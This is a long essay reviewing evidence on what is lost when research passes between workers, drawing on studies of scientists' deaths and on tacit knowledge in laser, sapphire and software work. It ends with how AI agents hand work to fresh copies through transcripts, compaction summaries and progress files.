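Onboarding can't take 80 minutes for every job, because longer jobs usually require more knowledge of the project. One writer used METR's multiplier, along with a stricter standard of 80% reliability, to push back a forecast of AI progress by more than three years. In the online discussion that followed, a commenter objected that the multiplier comes from people who bring months of experience to jobs that take ten minutes or an hour. The commenter argued that if a job takes an experienced person a month, a newcomer might need two months, or perhaps six in an especially tricky field, but not the 5 to 18 months that the multiplier implies. The writer agreed that the gap should narrow as jobs get longer, but was not sure how to correct for it and wanted more measurements.

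If these guesses are right, the multiplier falls from about ten on METR's jobs to between two and six on a month-long job, while the onboarding time rises from little more than an hour to between one and five months. The longer onboarding matters more when a succession of workers does the job. If every newcomer needs a month to learn the project, people who each stay for a week will never contribute anything unless their reading shortens the next person's.

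Ordinary employment also suggests that onboarding takes much longer than 80 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute economic value, and they cite a personnel magazine's estimate that onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. Employees often become useful about halfway through. Some of this time is spent learning a company's tools and habits, which a new member of a research group might already know. Because onboarding takes so long, Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the target for their forecasts. An AI that could work for a month might be able to learn a project on the job, as a new employee does.

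Someone who stays on a project spends most of this extra time only once. The maintainers' repairs took five minutes partly because they had already spent months with the code, and a contractor who had stayed for ten more repairs would probably not have needed another 80 minutes for each. The 5-to-18 gap therefore applies to workers who do one small job and leave, and would overstate the time lost by replacing somebody once a year.

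### When a research partner dies

It is hard to measure what research loses when people leave, because people often leave projects that are already going badly. Several economists have therefore studied unexpected or early deaths, which are unlikely to be related to how the research was going.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors, all medical school faculty members, and matched nearly all of them with researchers who had a similar record and an equally eminent coauthor who was still alive. They counted each researcher's publications, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

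After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with the matched researchers. Their output of papers written without the dead scientist fell by about 5%. The gap opened slowly, became statistically clear after three or four years and showed no sign of closing. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned imaginary dates of death to the living stars and found no effect using the same method.

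Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied more ordinary partnerships in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). They linked American patent records to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared about 14,000 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors to about 13,000 who had shared one with a living counterpart. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators were earning 4% less, or about $7,000 a year, than they otherwise would have. Their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

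Losing a coauthor seems to reduce a researcher's output even if the coauthor is still alive. Jaravel and colleagues cite a study by the economist Fabian Waldinger of scientists who lost colleagues when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish researchers. For an average researcher, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

These losses look small next to METR's factor of 5 to 18 because the survivors had far less to replace. They kept their own memories, laboratories and other colleagues, and lost one partner out of several. In the study of star scientists, the average coauthor had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them nine years before the death. Neither study followed people who continued the dead person's unfinished work from notes, so neither can show how much is lost in a handover. They do suggest that partnerships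 often contained something the survivors could not rebuild later.

The losses took time to appear, which also matters for anyone testing handovers. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could rely for a while on the star's last ideas and on existing grants, which typically run for three to five years. Among inventors, the decline was slowest in technologies where patents take a long time to develop. If losses in long research build up this way, a test that checks a project one month after a handover may miss most of them.

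### Ideas, contacts or shared understanding?

An eminent scientist can help coauthors obtain grants, find collaborators and get papers accepted. If the survivors had lost this kind of help, the effects of the deaths would mostly reflect the stars' influence rather than their understanding. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs of this. Some of the stars had recently sat on grant panels of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, or had written papers with people who did. Coauthors of these stars lost no more than other coauthors, and neither did the stars' former trainees. Coauthors of especially well-connected stars lost slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. The data could not rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors by influencing journal editors.

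A loss of shared project knowledge did not explain the results well either. If the survivors' output had fallen mainly because they lost someone who knew their joint work, the most frequent and most recent coauthors should have seen the largest drops. Their total output did fall slightly more than that of other coauthors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Those with ten or more joint papers even seemed to publish slightly more papers without the star than they had before, perhaps because they found new partners.

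The similarity of the two researchers' topics mattered more. For the quarter of coauthors whose work overlapped most with the star's, output fell by about 11% on top of the 6% drop among the others. The loss also seemed larger when other scientists had cited the star heavily, but the amount of the star's funding made little difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

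A star scientist's ideas may depend on decades of experience in a field, or on unusual talent, and both are lost when the scientist dies. A new instance of the same AI model would lack only its predecessor's memories, so less would probably be lost in such a handover than when a star scientist dies.

Among ordinary inventors, the partnership itself seems to have mattered more. Jaravel and colleagues found that survivors lost more if a larger share of their patents had been joint work with the dead inventor, or if the two had worked together recently. Averaged over the years after the death, survivors' patents fell by about 9%, but their patents without the dead partner's name fell by only 3%. On average, the survivors did not fully replace the lost joint projects with other work.

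Coworkers at the same company who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor did not suffer the same loss, and they patented slightly more. The loss therefore did not come from general disruption at the company. It was also about as large when one partner had worked at a university and the other at a private firm, so knowledge of a single employer's systems cannot explain it.

Two further results suggest that something valuable builds up over years of working together. The loss grew by a roughly constant amount with each year since the partners' first joint patent, and four additional years added about as much as the average loss. Survivors who worked among many inventors in the same technology found new partners more easily, but they lost just as much as survivors elsewhere. The loss therefore seems to come less from the difficulty of finding a suitable person than from the years a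 new partner needs to become as useful as the old one.

Jaravel and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not prove what caused the difference. Partners who stay together for ten years may have been better suited to each other from the start. Measuring time since the first joint patent partly reduces this problem, because the count continues after a collaboration ends. Partners may also have built up trust, or knowledge of how the other person works, rather than an understanding of the research. The loss was clearest when the dead partner had earned at least as much as the survivor. For partners who had earned less, the estimates were too imprecise to show a loss. If the partners had mainly shared a memory of joint projects, the death of a lower-earning partner should also have caused a loss.

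In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that American inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their company went bankrupt. People who had worked together before were likely to move to the same new firm, and the inventors who did so became more productive. This suggests that staying together has value in itself, and it is better evidence for that than the deaths are, because everyone was still alive and had the same skills. But the teams that moved together may have been the ones that worked best.

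### Newcomers with other plans

A field can make just as much progress after a leading scientist dies, even if the survivors publish less. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer papers in those fields afterward, but people who had never worked with them published markedly more. Azoulay et al. (2019) reported that these newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist during that person's lifetime.

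So the people who know a field best can also hold it back, and a newcomer who doesn't share their assumptions may do better. This is an advantage of replacing people, which the other measurements would not show. But the outsiders had not taken over the star's research program. They chose their own questions and brought knowledge from elsewhere, so they had little need of the star's unpublished notes or half-finished experiments, both of which someone finishing that program would have needed.

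## What do researchers understand that their records leave out?

Anybody who takes over an unfinished research program inherits its papers and notebooks, but the person who left may have known things that appear in neither. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts his starting observation, that "we can know more than we can tell", and his example of recognizing a familiar face. Most of us can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but we can't say how, so we couldn't write instructions for somebody else.

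Polanyi's remark may mean that people can't put some of what they know into words at a given moment, or that they never can. Better notes might solve the first problem, but if some knowledge can never be put into words, workers who never meet would lose some understanding at every handover, however carefully they wrote. The best-known evidence comes from studies of physicists who tried to copy each other's equipment.

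### A laser nobody could build from the literature

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. Higher pressure gives a more powerful beam, but an electric discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians prevented this by sending very short pulses across the tube rather than along it. The device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

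In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how this skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. By then, about thirteen new papers a quarter were citing the original article. Several groups had tried to build the laser from articles, preprints and internal reports alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one.

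Talking to someone who only knew the facts did not help. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. Even people who visited successful laboratories often had to go back, because what they built afterwards didn't work.

The missing detail could be as small as the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a large capacitor that supplies the laser's pulse. Somebody working from a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench and run a wire up to the top electrode. The diagram doesn't show how long the wire should be. A wire's inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current, grows with its length, and this wire was too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built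 one too. Many of them copied the short wire without knowing that its length mattered.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew about the wire, it is odd to call it knowledge. This also matters for handovers, because a fact that nobody knows can't be in the memory of the person who leaves. A successor who takes over the same bench keeps the short wire, and only someone who builds a new laser elsewhere is likely to get its length wrong. The risk is even smaller in software, where a successor can copy the whole program exactly, including parts whose importance nobody has noticed.

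In another case, the instructions called for more precision than was necessary. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a special curved profile. The laboratory that developed it passed on the equations for the curve, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British group found such precise machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminum banister rail.

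Even the experts did not fully understand their machines. One builder told Collins he had four theories of how his laser worked, all contradicting each other. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up without finding out why.

The study is a poor test of whether people could have written the skill down, because many of them did not want to pass it on. The early articles mainly served to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory said an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Hosts often answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything else. In 2021 Collins said the journals had contained very good information, a much more favorable judgment than the one he published in 1974.

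### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Secrecy seems to have mattered less in a case from the 1990s. Physicists who were planning gravitational wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such a mirror adds less noise at the frequencies they want to measure. They describe this property by a number called the quality factor, or Q. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second, the ringing falls to half its amplitude after a time

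`t = Q · ln 2 / (π · f)`

A team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. The test crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at that value the ringing would take 37 minutes to fall by half. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth tried to repeat the measurement, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, at which the ringing would fall by half in less than five minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures.

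*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows the Glasgow group as it learned to measure sapphire's Q, which is higher the more slowly a crystal's vibration dies away. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and uses a laser to track the vibration as it fades. Friction at the thread or clamp and leftover air both drain energy from the crystal, so mistakes nearly always make the measured Q too low.

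In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that he had misremembered the piece, which was not as good as he had told them. He returned in June 1999 with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, he and the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

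Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group was about equipment. They had used steel piano wire, in lengths similar to those planned for the full-size detectors. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk and kept the loop as short as possible, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain the crystal's energy. He greased the thread with lard, or with oil from his skin by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Glasgow physicists had suitable skin, and they recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. Checkhov also pumped out air for only half as long before each run, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for most of the adjustments.

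The group's leader thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. Before, the group would have been tempted to accept a result if several runs in one morning had given the same Q. Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed such a result.

Some of his technique was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, recommends a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touches the crystal. It also shows a crystal on a very short loop, but a reader could easily have taken this drawing for a simplified diagram. The experimenters had no words for the right amount of fat, so the book could not specify it.

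The Moscow team had been working on such measurements for about 20 years, but the Glasgow group learned what it needed in about three weeks of shared work, spread over a year. Understanding that took a long time to develop can apparently pass quickly to someone with the right general skills, if someone who has it is available to help. In July 1999 an Australian group reported briefly that it had independently repeated the Russian result with tungsten wire, so the shared work may not have been strictly necessary.

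### Which kinds could be written down?

Collins sorted the knowledge that passes through personal contact into five classes. Better notes would help with some of them much more than with others:

| Class | Why the record leaves it out | Could somebody write it down? | Hands and equipment, or thought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal has no room | Yes | Either |
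| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realize the newcomer needs it, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask | Yes, once somebody notices the gap | Either |
| Ostensive | The newcomer has to see or feel it | Not adequately in words, diagrams or photographs | Mostly hands and eyes, but also how much care to take |
| Unrecognized | The expert does it without realizing that it matters | The action, yes; its importance, only after somebody discovers it | Mostly equipment in these two studies |
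| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | Not at present, and perhaps never | Both, including the use of language |

The short loop of thread could belong to either of the first two classes. Knowledge of the right amount of grease is partly ostensive. A Glasgow physicist looked at the band of grease left on a crystal and judged that there wasn't quite enough, but couldn't have given a figure. Collins found that the last class played no major part in the sapphire measurements, because both groups already shared a broad language of science.

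A willing writer with a good idea of what the reader didn't know could therefore have recorded much of what the Glasgow group lacked. Byrnes's Alice has to judge what Bob doesn't know when she writes notes for him, and this is difficult even if she is honest and works hard. So mismatched salience is probably the biggest problem in the table for a succession of cooperative workers.

Collins also thought that words can't convey exactly how careful to be, for instance when adjusting the clamp. Work without equipment could have the same problem. A mathematician may know from experience that a certain kind of argument usually fails five times before it works, while a newcomer may give up after the second failure. Collins suggested that papers report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, a group reports that its first success took about 17 months and 165 runs, and that a new sample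 now takes about seven runs. A sentence like this from Moscow might have persuaded the Glasgow group to keep going after the first morning.

Whether a written instruction is enough also depends on who reads it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Polanyi's formula for riding a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins thought a robot with much faster reactions might.

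### What programmers know about their programs

Unlike a physical experiment, a computer program has a text that completely records what the machine will do. If a newcomer reads it and still lacks something important, the gap must be in their understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this gap is large and that documentation cannot close it.

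His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written one that worked well, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group A agreed to provide the program text with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. When group A reviewed group B's plans, it found several major cases where group B did not use facilities built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B had instead planned patches that would have ruined the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw this immediately and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

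The compiler case is better evidence against relying on notes than the laser case. Group A cooperated and had written down the relevant facts, but group B either overlooked them or did not see that they applied, and did not realize it had missed anything. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. About ten years after the original work, a member of group A learned that the old structure was still visible but that various additions had made it useless. Each addition may have passed its tests, so an employer who checked only whether the compiler worked could have thought every handover had gone smoothly.

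Naur also described a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documents that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and guidance, but regularly had problems that the experienced group could easily solve. The experienced group already understood the system, so the fact that they saw no use for more documents tells us little about what would have helped a newcomer.

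Naur explained such cases by saying that programmers build a theory of their program. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers know how each part of their program relates to the activity it supports, and why they wrote it that way. When somebody asks for a change, they can see how the new request resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this ability to rules, because nobody can state criteria for such similarities, or for those between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines.

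He concluded that it is "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documents alone. He advised a new team to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh, which he thought might cost no more. He then softened the claim, warning that recovery would be costly at best and might give the new team a different theory from the original team's. That may not matter much if the new theory also works.

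The argument about similarity doesn't rule out learning from records either. People learn to recognize faces from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. If a project keeps every past version of its program and the reason for each change, a newcomer has hundreds of examples of how the original programmers handled new requests. Naur thought newcomers also had to work closely with people who already had the theory, much as music students need a teacher. His evidence was cases he had seen or heard about from people involved. Nobody tested a second group B that had more time with the documents but no access to group A, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to time.

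### Mathematics in conversation and on paper

The geometer William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that mathematical knowledge was embedded in the minds and social life of the people working on a topic, and that "the written documents were not really primary". He held this view even though a published proof is supposed to contain everything needed to check it. A mathematician can often explain a new proof to a colleague in the same subfield in a few minutes. A talk to the same colleagues takes an hour, and the paper runs 15 or 20 pages and takes them hours or days to read. In conversation people can draw, gesture and ask about whatever they don't understand.

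Thurston thought formal writing tends to remove the ways of thinking that mathematicians use. They can think of the derivative of a function, for example, as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object at one instant, or what a curve looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. He remembered learning each of these as a separate idea and working to reconcile it with the others. Once somebody turns them into precise definitions, the differences between them begin to disappear.

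William Thurston had seen one of his own subjects decline even though its main results were in print. Early in his career he proved several major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers were dense and assumed background that few readers shared. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field. By 1993 he believed that few people understood anything close to what specialists had known back then, although some parts of the theory were still thriving. He also gave a reason unrelated to the records, which was that people thought he was proving everything and saw little chance of getting credit for theorems of their own.

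When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he changed his approach. Every couple of months he sent out notes in which he tried to convey how he really thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. He also gave many talks and explained the details in person to the few who wanted them. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts took longer to explain to the topologists than to the analysts. By 1993, quite a few mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject.

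The fuller notes probably helped, but Thurston was also lecturing, teaching and leaving more theorems for others to prove, so we can't separate the effects. The three weeks per section suggest that people willing to put in the time could recover much of his thinking from paper. Thurston added that in more algebraic fields, documents seem to come much closer to capturing how mathematicians understand the subject. *As Thurston Says* criticizes the habit of generalizing about mathematics from quotations by famous mathematicians, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice differ and change. Thurston's experience is therefore better evidence about his part of geometry than about mathematics as a whole.

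### Byrnes's web of concepts

Byrnes drew a similar conclusion from his month or two of work on an unusual lidar. In the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he said that the important ability was the one he had used over the previous weeks to explore the device and build concepts that fitted it, rather than the one he used in the second before answering a question about a weaker laser. He imagined giving a skilled tinkerer a machine unlike anything described on the internet. After weeks or months of taking it apart and changing its pieces, the tinkerer could suggest improvements immediately. He thought people build new fields of mathematics in a similar way.

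His argument depends on the concepts being connected. If they were independent, Alice could write a page about each one, and Bob could look up the page he needed. But a change to the laser affects several measures of performance, and each remedy has side effects. Fifty concepts form 1,225 pairs, and most probably don't matter, but Bob doesn't know which ones do. Byrnes therefore thinks that such work fails the tag-team test. For the same reason, he doubts that language models will ever manage it, since the knowledge is not in their training data and has to fit in the context window. He accepts that models absorb unfamiliar material better than people do over seconds or minutes, but thinks that people do far better over days, weeks and months.

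Ngo thought the comparison was unfair if it tested an AI on the questions the lidar expert had just spent a month studying. On lidar in general, GPT-4, the leading model at the time, would probably know things the expert didn't. Ngo also said his t-AGI scale limits only the human's time, so an AI can take any amount of time to match an expert's quick answer.

Byrnes replied with the example of Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, who can answer some questions in a second thanks to intuitions he has built up over many years. Byrnes thought that if GPT-4 couldn't answer such a question in five minutes, it probably couldn't in a thousand years. Ngo suspected that one would have to pick the questions carefully to find any like that. Byrnes answered that Witten could choose the question himself, and that knowing which areas are worth exploring is an important part of research.

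The claim about GPT-4 concerned a model from 2023, but the disagreement applies to human successors too. Suppose Bob can use Alice's equations to work out the effects of a weaker laser in an afternoon. Her experience would save an afternoon on that one question. But a designer may consider dozens of changes in a day and drop most of them within seconds. Bob could not work that fast, and he might never think of the best change.

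Byrnes didn't say what he had written down about the lidar, or whether a colleague had ever tried to take over from his notes. He had to invent his concepts, whereas a successor could start with a list of them and an explanation of why each was useful. Thurston observed that a good name can make an idea far easier to pass on, giving the example of "manifold", which replaces several lines of formulas. So the month or two Byrnes needed is not a good estimate of how long a successor would need.

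### Would fuller records have been enough?

By the time Collins published his laser study, one unusually detailed article on building the laser had appeared. It included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build the laser from it. Its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum, and to have somebody else machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. Even if it did, the attempt would not show that a written record is enough by itself, because the laboratory had needed the call, though a single call is much less help than the visits other laboratories had needed.

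None of these studies tested a complete working record. Articles and books mostly describe what worked, while a laboratory notebook also shows what failed and how often. The Glasgow group said patience was the main thing it learned. The Moscow notebooks probably showed how many runs Checkhov's team needed for each crystal, but nobody in Glasgow seems to have read them. Reading them might have taught the group to be patient without a visit, though probably not how much grease to use.

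More detail can also make it harder to find what matters. Group B already had the pages it needed, and a longer manual might have hidden them further. Similarly, a photograph of a working laser bench would have shown the short wire, but also everything else on the bench. One early version of the laser was housed in a plywood box, and a reader with only the photograph couldn't have known that the length of the wire mattered and the plywood didn't.

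## What survives when an AI model hands its work to a fresh copy?

As it works, an AI agent produces a nearly complete record of what it has read, tried and thought. Its instructions, written reasoning, commands and error messages all pass through the language model as text, and a program can save every word. No laboratory that Collins visited could have handed over a record this complete of its experts' work.

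### Pausing a run without losing anything

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works out how likely each possible next token is:

`p(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; θ)`

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far, and θ are the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. As long as the weights stay fixed, the calculation depends only on the tokens. The model builds up a large internal state as it reads, but the text and the weights determine that state, so a second copy that reads the same text will reach the same state, apart from tiny rounding differences.

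An operator can stop a run, load the transcript into a fresh copy of the model a month later, and continue from the same point. The operator can also start a hundred copies from one transcript and let each try a different next step. The copies will diverge because the software picks each token partly at random, but each starts with at least as much understanding as the original had. The operator must also save the files and programs the agent was working on, since the transcript may mention them without containing them.

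A fresh copy of a model recovers even half-formed hunches by rereading the transcript, because it recomputes them from the same text. People can't hand over work this way, because their notes leave out much of what they were thinking. As long as the transcript fits in the context window, a succession of copies easily passes Byrnes's tag-team test, even if one copy replaces another in the middle of a derivation.

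*REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the context windows of current agents at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, but agents fill the space quickly because every file they open and every search result counts toward the limit. In one of the paper's demonstrations, an agent trading with play money had to shorten its history 56 times in at most four days because it ran out of room. At that rate, this would happen more than 5,000 times in a year.

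Operators often shorten the history long before the context window is full, because models get worse at using what they have read as the text grows. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends shortening it at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for complex tasks and at 5,000 to 20,000 for some others.

### From one context window to the next

The usual way to shorten the history is compaction, in which the model replaces a long record of its work with a summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle for an agent with an 80,000-token window. The context begins with general instructions and the user's request, and the program adds each command and its result at the end. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the program asks the model to summarize the goal, the completed steps, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next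 steps. The model then continues in a new context that contains the general instructions, the summary, and an exact copy of the last two commands and their results.

Each later compaction summarizes a history that begins with the previous summary, so a detail that the agent will need much later has to survive every summary in between. If each compaction kept a given detail with 99% probability, independently of the others, the detail would have a 57% chance of surviving 56 compactions and practically no chance of surviving 5,000. Real losses aren't independent, since a fact that has survived ten summaries is presumably more likely to survive the next one. But repeated summarizing is still a poor way to store something for a year.

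A progress file avoids some of this copying. The agent writes its plan, results and lessons to a file on disk, where they stay until an agent changes them. When a fresh copy starts, it reads its instructions and the progress file, looks at the current state of the code or data, and picks the next piece of work. Before it stops, it updates the file for its successor. *ACM* (2026) describes a more elaborate version called ACE, in which the agent adds to and rewrites a "playbook" throughout its work. The old transcripts can also stay on disk, so compaction doesn't have to destroy anything. A later copy can search them if it realizes there is something to look for.

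### What a summary tends to drop

Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a simulation of planets orbiting a star. This imaginary table shows part of its transcript and what remains after compaction:

| What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| The agent switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, and the simulation ran 40% faster. | Nothing |
| A test of 1,000 steps looked fine, but after 200,000 steps the total energy had drifted by 3%, which is physically impossible. | Nothing |
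| The agent switched back to 64-bit numbers. | "The simulation uses 64-bit numbers." |
| A full run took nine hours. | "A full run takes nine hours. Next step: make it faster." |

Everything in the summary is true, but a fresh copy will probably notice that 32-bit numbers would save time, make the switch, run a short test and see no problem. A sentence saying that 32-bit numbers cause an energy drift in long runs would prevent this mistake. But the agent may have tried thirty things that day, and explaining them all would make the summary long.

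Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, ran into the same problem with real code. He wrote in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together. The optimization was still in the code, but the summary left out the reason for it.

Losing the details of what an agent did is often less serious than losing its reasons. In a test by Xia and colleagues, an agent had deleted some functions that its program needed. The summary mentioned the error and the backup copy but omitted the exact editing commands. After compaction, the agent reread both files, restored the functions and passed all nine checks. It could recover because the files showed what had changed, but they would not have shown an approach that had been tried and then completely reversed.

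A model writing notes for a copy of itself has an advantage over one person writing for another, because the copy has the same training and will probably try the same ideas. A model that has just wasted an hour on 32-bit numbers has good reason to expect the copy to try them too.

### Transcripts, notes and weights

Notes and transcripts both give the model text to read. The third way to pass on experience is to train the model further, so that the experience changes its weights.

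| Carrier | Capacity | Cost | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | One context window, about 200,000 to a million tokens | The model has to process all of it, and uses long texts less well | Everything the model read and wrote, including dead ends |
| Selected notes | Almost unlimited on disk, but the model can load only one window's worth at a time | Cheap to read, but the writer must judge what will matter | Whatever the writer thought worth recording, in a form that people can check and correct |
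| Changed weights | No fixed limit, but new learning can damage old abilities | A round of training for each update, which is hard to undo | Facts, skills and habits, without a readable record |

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists the drawbacks of repeated training as heavy computation, the risk of forgetting general abilities, and the lack of a reliable way to reverse mistakes. Reversing mistakes matters in research because people often discover months later that an early result was wrong. A false sentence is easy to delete from a progress file, but nobody can locate a false belief in a model's weights and simply remove it.

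### How much does compaction cost?

Li and colleagues compared compaction with a longer window on the same tasks, using an open model called GLM-4.5-Air. The tasks were 200 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. One version of the agent had an 80,000-token window and could compact up to three times. The other had a 160,000-token window and no compaction. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded, averaged over three runs:

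| Model | 80,000 tokens with compaction | 160,000 tokens without compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Trained without compaction | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| Trained with compaction | 66.4 | 61.8 |

Scores varied by one to three points between runs, so compaction made no measurable difference before the extra training. After that training, each model did better in the setting it had trained in. The comparison slightly favors compaction, because an agent that compacts three times can use up to 320,000 tokens in total. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every summary loses something vital.

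The quality of the summary matters. Li and colleagues had a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, attempt all the repairs while different models wrote its summaries. It succeeded on 49.0% of repairs with the weakest summarizer, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with the best summarizer.

Models can also learn to write better summaries. Li and colleagues rewarded the model only when the whole task succeeded, and applied this reward to both the summaries and the ordinary work, without specifying what a good summary should contain. During training, the summaries became longer and more detailed. When the researchers left the summaries out of the training signal, the summaries became shorter. A model in training can go through thousands of handovers and adjust to the results, whereas a person rarely finds out which missing sentence delayed a successor by a week.

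Failures that appear long after a poor summary are harder to learn from. *RECAP* (2026) points out that a poor summary may affect many later actions and summaries, so the final result is weak evidence of which summary caused the failure. *RECAP* therefore trains the model to act on the shortened history as it would have acted on the full one.

Xia and colleagues found a small but clear loss on a different kind of task. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, had to answer 92 questions about large collections of documents and cite the right sources. They gave it the documents, a summary, a longer summary, or a summary with a memory supplement. A separate network, trained to turn a long history into a few thousand lists of numbers, produced the supplement. The model processes these lists as if they were tokens, though they don't correspond to any words.

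| What the model could read | Average length in tokens | Findings recovered | Citation score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 96,872 | 72.5 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Summary | 1,393 | 67.6 | 57.0 | 39.8 |
| Longer summary | up to about 5,000 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 39.8 |
| Summary and memory supplement | 5,024 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 43.4 |

The plain summary was about 70 times shorter than the documents and kept 92% of the combined score. Adding more text didn't help, but adding the same amount of wordless memory closed the gap. This looks a little like tacit knowledge, because the history contained something useful that the longer summary didn't express. Text may still have been able to express it, since most of the gain came from better citations, and a well-designed index of which document said what might have achieved the same.

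The supplement also helped agents on longer tasks. Qwen's score rose from 35.5 to 45.3 on 600 business workflows and from 33.4 to 41.0 on 65 professional tasks. On 1,266 difficult web searches, it rose only from 74 to 77, but the agent got identical results from the same tool about 14 times per task instead of 20. In all these tests, the agents could look up their exact history with or without the supplement. So a complete archive did not make up for everything the summary left out, presumably because the agents didn't always know when to consult it.

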